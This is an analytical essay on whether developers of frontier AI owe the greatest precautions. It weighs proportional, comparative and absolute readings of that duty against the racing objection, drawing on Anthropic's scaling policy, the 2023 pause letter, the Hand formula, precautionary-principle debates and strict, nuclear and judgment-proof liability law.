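# Whether developers of the most powerful technologies owe the greatest precautions

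## The claim, the objection and the terms of the dispute

Few people reject outright the old idea that whoever builds the most dangerous technology should take the most care. It underlies the rules for explosives works, nuclear power stations and laboratories that handle deadly viruses. In recent years it has also become central to an argument about artificial intelligence, because a few companies now build AI systems that their own executives say could cause a catastrophe.

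The dispute is only partly about whether the danger exists. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, joined more than 350 researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. People who agree on that much still disagree about what developers ought to do. Some of them disagree because they mean different things by "the most care". The rest of the disagreement comes from the objection that a careful developer may fall behind a careless one, whatever the size of the danger.

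### Hazard, risk and precaution

The *hazard* of a technology is the harm it could do if it went wrong or someone misused it, however unlikely that is. A fire at a candle maker's might gut the workshop, while an explosion at a fireworks maker's might destroy half the street. Making fireworks therefore has the greater hazard, even if the fireworks maker has never had an accident.

*Expected harm* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the candle maker runs a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fire that costs £50,000, and the fireworks maker a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that costs £20 million. The expected harms are £500 and £20,000 a year. The fireworks maker's expected harm is forty times as large, even though its accident is a tenth as likely.

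A *precaution* is anything a person or company does to lower the probability or the size of a harm. The fireworks maker can store its powder in small separate sheds, train its staff, wait until a new fuse has passed its tests, or decide not to make the largest shells at all. The last two, delay and abstention, are the precautions a company with competitors most dislikes. If the sheds and the training cut the chance of an explosion to 1 in 10,000, the remaining expected harm of £2,000 a year is the *residual risk*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the same idea in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, where it promises to report "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations".

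In AI, a *frontier developer* is a company that builds models at or near the highest capability of the time, so there can be several at once. A developer's *lead* is how far it is ahead of the next developer in capability, measured in time or performance.

Capability and hazard are different, though people often conflate them. A model that writes better poetry than its rivals is more capable but no more dangerous. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it is dangerous even if four other companies have one just like it. Developers still use capability as a proxy for hazard because they can test what a model can do before anything goes wrong. Anthropic has a table based on this principle. One row covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate-level science background make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could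 replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to make a novel weapon. The company recommends similar kinds of safeguards for both, with a higher standard of protection for the second.

### Three readings of the claim

That table is an example of the *proportional* reading, on which care should rise with the possible harm. The best-known statement of this reading for AI is the "Importance Principle", one of the Asilomar AI Principles that researchers drew up around a conference in California in 2017. The principle, which Conn (2017) discussed in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, is that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and that people should plan for it and manage it "with commensurate care and resources".

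Under the Importance Principle, care should be commensurate with the size of the change AI could bring. The next principle in the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) ties mitigation efforts to the expected impact of the risks. The difference matters a good deal for a technology with no accident record. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe very unlikely can accept a duty scaled to expected harm and conclude that little is due. A duty scaled to hazard leaves that person less room to conclude this, because the size of the hazard doesn't depend on its probability.

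The phrase reached a much larger public on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. More than 1,000 people signed in March, by Goudarzi's account, and 27,565 had signed by May 5. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among them. The signatories repeated the 2017 sentence and complained that nobody was doing the planning it called for, even though the laboratories had spent recent months in an "out-of-control race".

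The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on AI in general could continue, including work to make existing systems more accurate and easier to understand. As evidence that societies can hold a technology back, they listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which covers experiments that give pathogens new or stronger abilities. These precedents are suggestive at best, because the list doesn't show how close the rivals were in each case or how much anyone gave up by stopping.

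On the *comparative* reading, the leading developer should be more careful than all the others. If care only had to be proportionate to hazard, two fireworks makers with the same amount of the same powder would owe equal care, but on the comparative reading, whichever one is ahead owes more. One might think this because the leader meets new dangers first, with nobody else's mistakes to learn from, and because its lead gives it some time to spare.

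The closest thing to this in a company's own rules is Anthropic's "Anthropic in the lead" commitment. It applies if the company has, or is about to have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research itself, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead". A purely comparative standard is weak because a leader can meet it by being slightly more careful than reckless competitors.

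The *absolute* reading closes that gap by holding that nobody should build until residual risk is below a fixed limit, wherever they stand in the field. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), an earlier version of the same framework, took this form. In it, the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". A blunter version appears in the lawsuit that four nonprofits brought in November 2026 to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models. "No other industry", they wrote in a passage quoted by Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The nonprofits are comparing AI with other industries and directly challenging the idea that someone will build the technology regardless.

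People who make the claim often combine these readings without saying so. The 2023 signatories wanted powerful systems developed "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, which is an absolute condition. In the next sentence they wanted that confidence to "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects", which is a proportional one. Anthropic likewise combined the two in the summary of its 2025 policy, promising a ceiling on risk and calling its approach "proportional".

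This is consistent, because a fixed ceiling already requires more work from whoever starts with the larger expected harm. But the readings can give different answers in particular cases. Suppose the town sets a limit of £1,000 a year in expected harm. The candle maker, at £500, can carry on as before. The fireworks maker has cut its figure from £20,000 to £2,000, has spent far more on safety than the candle maker, and is more careful than the other fireworks maker across the river, who keeps all the powder in one barn. It has a good case on the proportional and comparative readings, but on the absolute reading it has to close until it can halve its expected harm.

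### The objection

Precautions take time. While one developer tests and waits, its rivals keep building, and they will overtake it if they are close behind. The technology then arrives at about the same time as it would have anyway, but from developers who took less care, and the careful developer has lost its chance to affect what happens next. A developer that takes the precautions the claim demands in order to make the world safer may therefore make it more dangerous.

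Anthropic says it gave up the unconditional promise of 2025 because, if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. In June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company had raised the same worry about a possible pause in AI development, saying that a slowdown without coordination could let the "least cautious" catch up. A company with a product to sell has an interest in believing this, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make the argument wrong.

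The argument needs four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false.

The objection holds only if precautions slow the developer down. Delay does so by definition, but other precautions may cost mainly money, such as better security for the stored model or a monitoring team that works alongside the builders. The columnist John Thornhill goes further in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), warning that a disaster would set off a public backlash and an overreaction from regulators. If so, haste could delay the industry more than care would. This is a good argument about AI as a whole over several years, but it is weaker as advice to a single company. The backlash would probably fall on careful and careless developers alike, and a company that skips a three-month test still gains three months on its rivals until the disaster happens.

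The premise also requires rivals to be close. A developer that is twelve months ahead can spend three months on tests and still be nine months ahead. With a lead of one month, the same tests would put it two months behind, assuming that the rival doesn't stop to test anything. Whether the premise is true therefore has to be measured, and the answer can change from year to year or differ between capabilities. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it holds a significant lead applies this reasoning as policy.

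The objection also assumes that the rivals are less careful. If the company that overtakes takes the same precautions, the one that falls behind loses money and prestige, but the public is no worse off. This assumption is awkward because each developer has to judge its own competitors and can easily suppose that it is the responsible one, so several companies can each believe that the others are less careful. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests a partial check in an essay on principles for the race to build advanced AI. Decision-makers facing a choice that might lead to disaster should ask which rules would be good for everyone in a similar position to adopt, and not rely only on their own estimate of what is best. There is also some evidence that more than one firm is cautious. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff of several fiercely competing AI companies had signed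 a joint statement on preparing the means for a slowdown. But staff who sign statements don't usually set release dates, so this is better evidence of what people inside the companies want than of how the companies will behave.

Finally, leading has to give a developer influence over the outcome. In Anthropic's account, responsible developers who fell behind would lose the ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit. This is plausible, since a company at the front can study the most capable models directly, and governments may be more willing to listen to it. But if the company in second place can do most of this too, a developer loses little by giving up first place. And if customers, investors and governments decide how the technology is used, the leading company may have much less influence than it thinks.

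Even if all four premises hold, they weaken some versions of the claim more than others. They weaken the absolute reading most, because it requires a developer to stop whatever the others are doing. They also weaken the comparative reading when the lead is short, because extra care by the leader then changes who is ahead. They leave the proportional reading largely intact for precautions that cost money but take little time.

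Every reading of the claim largely survives the objection if all developers take the precaution together. The 2023 signatories seem to have recognized this. They asked for a public, verifiable pause that covered "all key actors", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. The staff statement of July 2026 asked Washington to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools but, according to Fortune, did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Anthropic wants a mechanism that would let laboratories verify that their rivals have stopped or slowed, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. So people who press the claim and people who press the objection sometimes ask governments for much the same thing, but they disagree about what a developer should do in the meantime.

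Three questions run through the whole dispute:

- **How much care does a given hazard call for?** The answer depends on whether care should follow hazard or expected harm, and on whether there is some level of residual risk that no amount of effort excuses.
- **Who owes it?** The duty might fall on whoever is in front, on every frontier developer, or on anyone at all whose product could do harm on that scale.
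- **Does the duty depend on what others do?** On the absolute reading it does not. If the objection is right, a developer has to look at its rivals before it can know what care requires of it.

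## Why greater possible harm calls for greater care

The usual argument for scaling care to danger is that a precaution is worth taking when the harm it prevents outweighs the burden of taking it. The same precaution prevents more harm when the danger is greater, so greater dangers justify more burdensome precautions. American lawyers know this reasoning from United States v. Carroll Towing Co. (1947), a case about a sunken barge.

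### The Hand formula

In January 1944, two men from a tug in New York harbor adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges, and the barges broke adrift soon afterwards. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant, who should have been aboard, had gone ashore the evening before. He could have found the leak and called the nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

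Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is at fault if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger is greater when a storm threatens or when crews are constantly moving barges, but also that a bargee must be free to go ashore at times. He thought it fair to require someone aboard during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbor, and he left open whether the owner needed anyone there at night. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

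Most precautions reduce a danger without removing it, so the right comparison is between a precaution's burden and the harm it averts. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and cuts the annual probability of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a drop of 9 in 10,000. If the accident would cost $10 trillion, the measure averts $9 billion of expected harm a year, nine times what it costs. If the accident would cost $100 million, the same reduction in probability averts only $90,000 a year, far less than the measure costs. The measure breaks even when the accident would cost about $1.1 trillion.

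The same reasoning shows when to stop spending on care. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2005) writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the harm. The best level of care minimizes the total cost, x + p(x)h. At that level, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, or −p′(x)h = 1. If h then doubles, another dollar of care reduces expected harm by about two dollars, so spending more is worthwhile. Each further dollar reduces expected harm a little less, until spending more is no longer worthwhile, at a higher level of care than before.

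How much more care is justified depends on how fast precautions lose their effect. Suppose each additional $1 billion a year cuts the probability of disaster by 90%. With $10 trillion at stake, the first billion averts $9 billion in expected harm and the second averts only $900 million, so only the first is worth spending. With $100 trillion at stake, it is worth spending two. In this example, ten times the hazard justifies twice the spending. The formula therefore supports the proportional reading of the claim only loosely, since it implies that care should rise with the possible harm but not that it should rise at the same rate.

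The formula doesn't include a developer's rank among its rivals, so the view that precautions should depend on rank needs other support. Rivals can still affect the result, because a precaution prevents less harm than it seems to if another company would cause the same accident anyway.

### Care and activity

Suppose that nobody can get the yearly probability of an accident below 1 in 10,000, however much they spend. The expected harm is then $1 billion a year if the accident would cost $10 trillion, and $10 billion a year if it would cost $100 trillion. The larger hazard may be a reason to do less of the dangerous activity, or to give it up, but it is no reason to spend more on extra precautions that would not lower the probability further.

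*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of drivers and pedestrians to show that the level of care and the level of activity are separate decisions. A driver chooses both how carefully to drive and how much to drive. Even careful drivers sometimes hit people, and if the law requires only careful driving, drivers have no reason to count that remaining risk when they decide whether to go out. If a trip is worth $3 to the driver, after fuel and the effort of driving carefully, and imposes $4 of expected harm on pedestrians, the driver will go, even though people as a whole would be better off without the trip.

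Courts rarely ask whether a careful driver should have driven less, partly because the right amount of driving is hard for them to determine. Strict liability makes drivers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, which gives them a reason to work out the right amount themselves. In the later survey, Shavell adds that excess activity matters more when more expected harm remains after due care. So whether liability is strict matters most for the most hazardous technologies.

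An AI company can test every model thoroughly and still create a large total risk by releasing many of them. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes this point in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was willing to accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development because AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström warns against allowing 2% for each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because a model that closely resembles a harmless predecessor probably adds much less new risk. But a limit for each model does not limit the total, especially when several companies are releasing models.

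### Losses nobody can learn from

When a bridge falls down, engineers find out why and build the next one better. Expected-harm calculations also rely on repetition. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With numbers that large, luck averages out, so about 100 more people will die each year if belts are optional.

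Luck does not average out over a single decision. Suppose the choice is between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing fifty people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but nobody can know in advance which choice will kill fewer people. Hansson concludes that there is no compelling reason to follow expected value in such a case, taken alone. Some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are so extreme that they would not average out even if people made every other decision by expected value.

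A gambler could use the same freedom to take the bigger risk, so the case for being more cautious than the expected value recommends comes from irreversibility. A developer that can start small, watch for trouble and correct it can safely leave some precautions until later. If the first serious failure could be the last, the developer has to take all its precautions beforehand, and it will have no chance to learn that it underestimated the danger a hundredfold. Aversion to rare, large losses is also common in ordinary life. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs 20 cents less on average.

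The trouble with this argument is that it can justify almost any amount of caution. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Counting the 10^16 people who might live in the future, according to one of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's more conservative estimates, raises the figure to 10 billion. With Bostrom's largest estimates, even a 1 in 10^30 chance amounts to trillions of expected deaths. Even crossing a road would then be unjustifiable, because it has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe.

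Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight but does not treat the calculation as decisive, which is reasonable. Evidence and argument can support a probability of 1 in 100, but nobody could have good grounds for choosing 1 in 10^30 over 1 in 10^25. Häggström puts the current risk from AI well into double-digit percentages. People can dispute that estimate, but if it is anywhere near right, the objection about tiny probabilities doesn't apply.

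### Risks imposed on other people

Expected harm also leaves out who suffers it. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the manager sends in the only repairman who can fix it, the repairman has a 90% chance of dying. If the manager lets the gas out instead, 10,000 neighbors each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, for ten expected deaths. Minimizing expected deaths means sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to do so, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person.

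Hansson's alternative starts from a presumption that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. He proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". People do trade risks. Someone may live near a factory whose products they never buy, and buy things made near somebody else's home. Requiring each activity to benefit everyone it endangers would end all driving, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car trip. Requiring everyone's actual consent would have the same result, since each person could veto everyone else's car and coal fire.

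On this test, the greater the risk, the more each exposed person must benefit, and a developer can pass it by lowering the risk or by sharing the benefits more widely. A company whose product could harm everyone must be able to justify it to people who will never use it. Häggström compares the release of a powerful AI model to a taxi driver's offer to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, though the driver, unlike the developer, asks the people at risk.

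No company could ask eight billion people for consent, and a rule that gave each of them a veto would have stopped most of the technological progress that made societies rich. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He acknowledges that no such elections have taken place. His argument is a good criticism of companies that make these decisions on their own, but it is less useful for deciding how much testing they owe, because a company could be reckless with voters' consent or very careful without it.

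### Knowledge, control and power

Developers also have duties because of their position. They know their product best and can test it before outsiders see it. This is a practical reason to put the burden of proof on them, as Häggström does when he says that AI developers should convincingly show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. They can often make the product safer more cheaply than anyone else can. They also profit from it, so it seems unfair for other people to bear the harm from accidents.

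None of these reasons puts the whole duty on the developer. Legal scholars call whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply the *least-cost avoider*, but Shavell points out that the idea assumes one party can prevent the accident alone. When both sides can reduce the danger, as drivers and pedestrians can, both should take care. By the same reasoning, a hospital that uses an AI model owes some care, as does the company that trained it. The hospital's patients also share in the benefits. Knowledge, control and benefit help to settle who owes care, but they do little to settle how much, since they apply to the candle maker as well as to the fireworks maker.

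In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979; English translation 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas tied responsibility to the scale of what people can do. He argued that earlier ethics dealt mainly with neighbors and contemporaries because human action reached little further. People could not seriously damage nature as a whole or threaten the survival of the species, so they were not responsible for protecting either. Modern technology gave them that power, and Jonas thought it also made them responsible for both.

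Jonas modeled this duty on a parent's duty to a newborn child. The child depends on the parent to survive, and this is enough to create a duty, without a contract or anything in return. Future generations depend on the living in much the same way. Because technological power reaches further than anyone can predict, Jonas thought people had a duty to find out about its remote effects. When the stakes were high enough, he thought they should also give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, even though people may gamble with their own lives.

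Power can also do good, however. If responsibility comes with power, a company that could cure a disease is responsible for the patients it leaves uncured as well as for the people it endangers. Jonas answered that humanity can do without the greatest improvements but cannot survive the greatest disasters. His argument is convincing for extinction but much less so for smaller disasters, because people also die for lack of new medicines.

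### The dangers of precaution

Jonas gives more weight to the bad forecast, which brings him close to the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules about acting before anyone has proved harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, or forbid the activity until evidence shows it will do no damage.

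Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle. Governments can match their response to the evidence, with more research when the signs of harm are weak, public disclosure when they are somewhat stronger, and controls when they are stronger still. He objects to the strong form because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Long trials protect patients from unsafe drugs, but some people die while waiting for drugs that would have saved them. If a country bans nuclear power to avoid a meltdown, it may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water can make the water so expensive that households dig private wells, which may contain even more arsenic. Sunstein argues that anyone who thinks the principle gives a clear answer in these cases has considered only some of the risks.

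The same objection applies to AI, because people will die if developers hold back a technology that could save them. But the same calculation can include both these deaths and the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system would save 100,000 lives a year. Delaying it by a year would then result in 100,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 80,000. If the system would save 10 million lives a year, the delay would have to lower that probability by 1 in 800.

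So the lives lost through delay are a reason to require a precaution to achieve more, but a greater hazard still justifies a longer delay. The objection counts heavily against delays that achieve nothing, such as a year-long pause in which patients die and developers learn nothing about how to make their systems safer.

### Acting without probabilities

All these calculations need probabilities, but a new technology often has no record from which to estimate them. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, which people can measure, from *uncertainty*, which they cannot. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and he thinks there is no sound basis for an answer. Some economists argue that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they have in mind. Sunstein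 responds that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this wouldn't show that the dogs never face real uncertainty.

The size of a possible harm matters even when its probability is unknown. Hansson describes checking a revolver carefully and concluding that it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse, because the check was good enough for most purposes but not for that one. People need better evidence when a mistake would do more harm, and collecting that evidence is itself a precaution.

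Sometimes a rough judgment is enough. The $1 billion measure in the earlier example is worth taking if it lowers the annual probability of a $10 trillion loss by more than 1 in 10,000. Regulators only have to judge whether the reduction is larger than that, not its exact size. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when regulators know at least the range of costs and benefits.

Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, proposed a precautionary principle of his own, the *Anti-Catastrophe Principle*, for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators facing such risks might do best to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called *maximin*. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two offers. One brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the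 wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would take the second offer.

Gardiner, following the political philosopher John Rawls, thinks the maximin rule applies to a realistic threat when three conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about the gains they would give up. AI does not clearly meet the third condition, since Sunstein says that eliminating its worst cases would mean losing extraordinary benefits in health, safety and wealth. A society that spent whatever it took to remove one catastrophe of unknown probability might also have no money left to prevent serious harms that are 90% likely to happen. Sunstein therefore wants regulators to consider how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it, rather than apply maximin mechanically.

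In *Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2012) gives a way to calculate this kind of judgment without using probabilities. His α-precautionary principle gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. In an example from Sunstein, a cautious option has outcomes between −5 and 10, and a bold one has outcomes between −6 and 15. The cautious option scores higher only if α is more than 5/6. If the bold option's worst outcome is −1,000 instead, any α above 1/200 is enough. The choice of α is a matter of attitude, and reasonable people may choose differently, but a large enough hazard will make almost anyone cautious, whatever weight they choose.

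Sunstein ends by defending strong protective measures against possible catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He writes, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it". Given his concern about lost benefits, his argument supports thorough testing, tight security and some months of delay more firmly than never building the technology. Never building it would be justified only if the danger remained very large after every other precaution had been taken, or if the benefits were small.

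## Legal duties of those who carry on dangerous activities

Courts usually let a dangerous business run and decide afterwards who pays for any damage. For most accidents, liability depends on whether somebody was careless, roughly as the Hand formula defines carelessness. For a few unusual hazards, judges apply strict liability, which means the operator pays however careful it was.

### Liability without fault

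The rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). In 1860 the mill owner John Rylands hired competent contractors to build a reservoir in Lancashire. They came across old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly. Soon after Rylands began to fill the reservoir, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's neighboring coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. The judges approved a rule stated by Justice Blackburn in the court below, that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, which later judges took to mean unusual ones.

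English judges then narrowed the rule. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), an inspector injured by an exploding shell inside a munitions factory lost her case because nothing had escaped from the premises.

American courts developed the idea further. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous":

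- a high degree of risk of some harm to other people or their property
- a likelihood that the harm will be great
- an inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
- how far the activity is from being common usage
- how unsuitable it is for the place where it happens
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The judge, not the jury, weighs these factors, and no single one is decisive. Blasting with dynamite in a city is the textbook example of an abnormally dangerous activity. The *Restatement (Third)* reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The test no longer considers the activity's location or social value. Dropping social value makes sense because a very beneficial activity can usually afford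 to pay for the damage it does.

Under both versions, the risk that remains after reasonable care matters, so a large hazard alone is not enough for strict liability. If ordinary care makes an explosives store very safe, its owner has a good argument that the usual negligence rule should apply, however large an explosion could be.

The Supreme Court of India went further in *M.C. Mehta v Union of India* (1987). In December 1985, oleum, a fuming form of sulfuric acid, leaked from a fertilizer company's plant in Delhi. A year earlier, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people. The court declined to follow *Rylands*, which allows some excuses, such as an act of God or sabotage by a stranger. It held that an enterprise in a hazardous industry has an absolute duty to the community and must compensate everyone it harms, with no exceptions, partly because only the enterprise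 has the resources to discover the dangers and guard against them.

The judges also wanted compensation to rise with the size and wealth of the enterprise, so that it would deter large companies. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the principle that the most powerful owe the most, but wealth is a poor measure of hazard. Under this rule, a huge company with one small tank of chlorine could pay more for the same injury than a small company with fifty tanks. A company that always pays for all the harm it does already has a reason to take proper care. Charging it extra makes more sense if it often escapes paying, for instance when victims can't prove what made them ill. The rule also had little effect on compensation for the disaster that prompted it, since the same court approved a $470 million settlement for Bhopal in 1989 without using the Mehta formula.

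### Industry custom and the limits of care

Courts still judge most accidents by the standard of negligence, and a company that has done what all its competitors do will say that it was careful enough. Judge Hand rejected this defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before his barge formula. Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast ran into a gale, and the barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed the forecasts that would have sent them into harbor. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Hand found the tugs unseaworthy anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. "Courts must in the end say what is required", he wrote. As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the decision depended on how the cost of a receiver compared with the cost of the lost cargo.

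American courts give some weight to an industry's custom as evidence of what precautions are practical, but skipping a test is not reasonable just because a developer's rivals all skip it too. A company that is ahead of the field may have no custom to follow.

Judge Richard Posner gave the best-known defense of the negligence standard for dangerous activities in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990). In 1979 a tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, began to leak in a rail yard near Chicago. About a quarter of the load escaped, the authorities evacuated nearby homes for a few hours, and the railroad had to spend almost $1 million on the cleanup. It sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical, arguing that shipping acrylonitrile through a large city was abnormally dangerous.

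Posner disagreed. The chemical leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect the car properly, not because it had eaten through the car, and the threat of a negligence suit is enough to make people inspect tank cars. Strict liability is useful when care can't prevent accidents, because it gives a company a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it. Here the alternatives were poor, since most rail routes meet in big cities and a detour would have been longer and perhaps on worse track. Posner also insisted that the law classifies activities rather than substances, since a deadly chemical may still be safe to transport with ordinary care.

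Posner's argument is convincing for tank cars but weaker where nobody can tell after an accident whether better care would have prevented it. A court can apply strict liability knowing only who caused the harm, but to find negligence it also has to know what a careful company would have done.

### Nuclear power

Lawmakers made the nuclear power industry strictly liable for accidents but limited how much anyone would have to pay. In the United States, victims of a serious enough release of radiation do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 originally limited the total for one accident to $560 million, of which the government would provide $500 million. Reactor owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The owners are not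 liable for anything above that amount, though Congress may decide to provide more.

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 set up a similar system for many other countries. They *channel* liability to the operator, so victims can claim only from the operator and generally not from the company that designed or built the reactor. American law reaches much the same result by having the operator's insurance cover anyone else who is liable.

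People who want strict rules for AI and people who want to protect its developers can both cite the nuclear liability system. Victims know whom to sue, and money is available to compensate them. Nuclear operators also remain liable for damage done by others if poor security made it possible, and Kierans and colleagues want to apply this rule to AI companies whose models are misused. But an operator's liability is capped, so it stops rising when an accident becomes a catastrophe. As Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap does not limit the harm. Channeling liability to the operator also removes one of the reactor builder's reasons to be careful.

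An operator with unlimited liability may still be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the plant's owner, TEPCO, could compensate the victims only with government support.

### Companies that cannot pay

TEPCO's position is an example of what economists call the *judgment-proof problem*, which Shavell analyzed in a 1986 article. A company that might cause a harm h larger than its assets y can lose only y. It therefore minimizes x + p(x)y, where x is its spending on care and p(x) is the probability of the harm, although the total cost to society is x + p(x)h. It stops spending when −p′(x)y = 1, which is too early to minimize the cost to society.

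The earlier $1 billion measure cuts the annual probability of a $10 trillion accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and is well worth its cost to society. But a company from which a court could collect at most $500 billion would save only $450 million a year in expected payments, so on financial grounds it would skip the measure. Under strict liability, the company would need assets of about $1.1 trillion before the measure paid for itself.

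Negligence does slightly better than strict liability here, even though strict liability sounds tougher. If a court would treat a company without the measure as careless and excuse a company that had it, taking the measure removes the company's whole 1 in 1,000 risk of having to pay. The measure is then worth taking for a company with at least $1 trillion in assets, though a company with $500 billion would still do without it. This depends on the court choosing the right measure.

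A developer's high stock market value is less help in paying damages than it seems, because its shares would probably collapse after a catastrophe, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested. In the worst case, the catastrophe would leave no survivors to claim damages.

The usual remedy is to act before an accident, through safety rules or compulsory insurance. Safety rules enforced by inspection bind a poor company as much as a rich one. Compulsory insurance replaces a remote chance of bankruptcy with an annual premium, which can be lower for a company that takes more care. This works only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and the coverage is large compared with the harm. If the insurer can't observe care, insurance may make things worse, because the company pays the same premium whatever it does.

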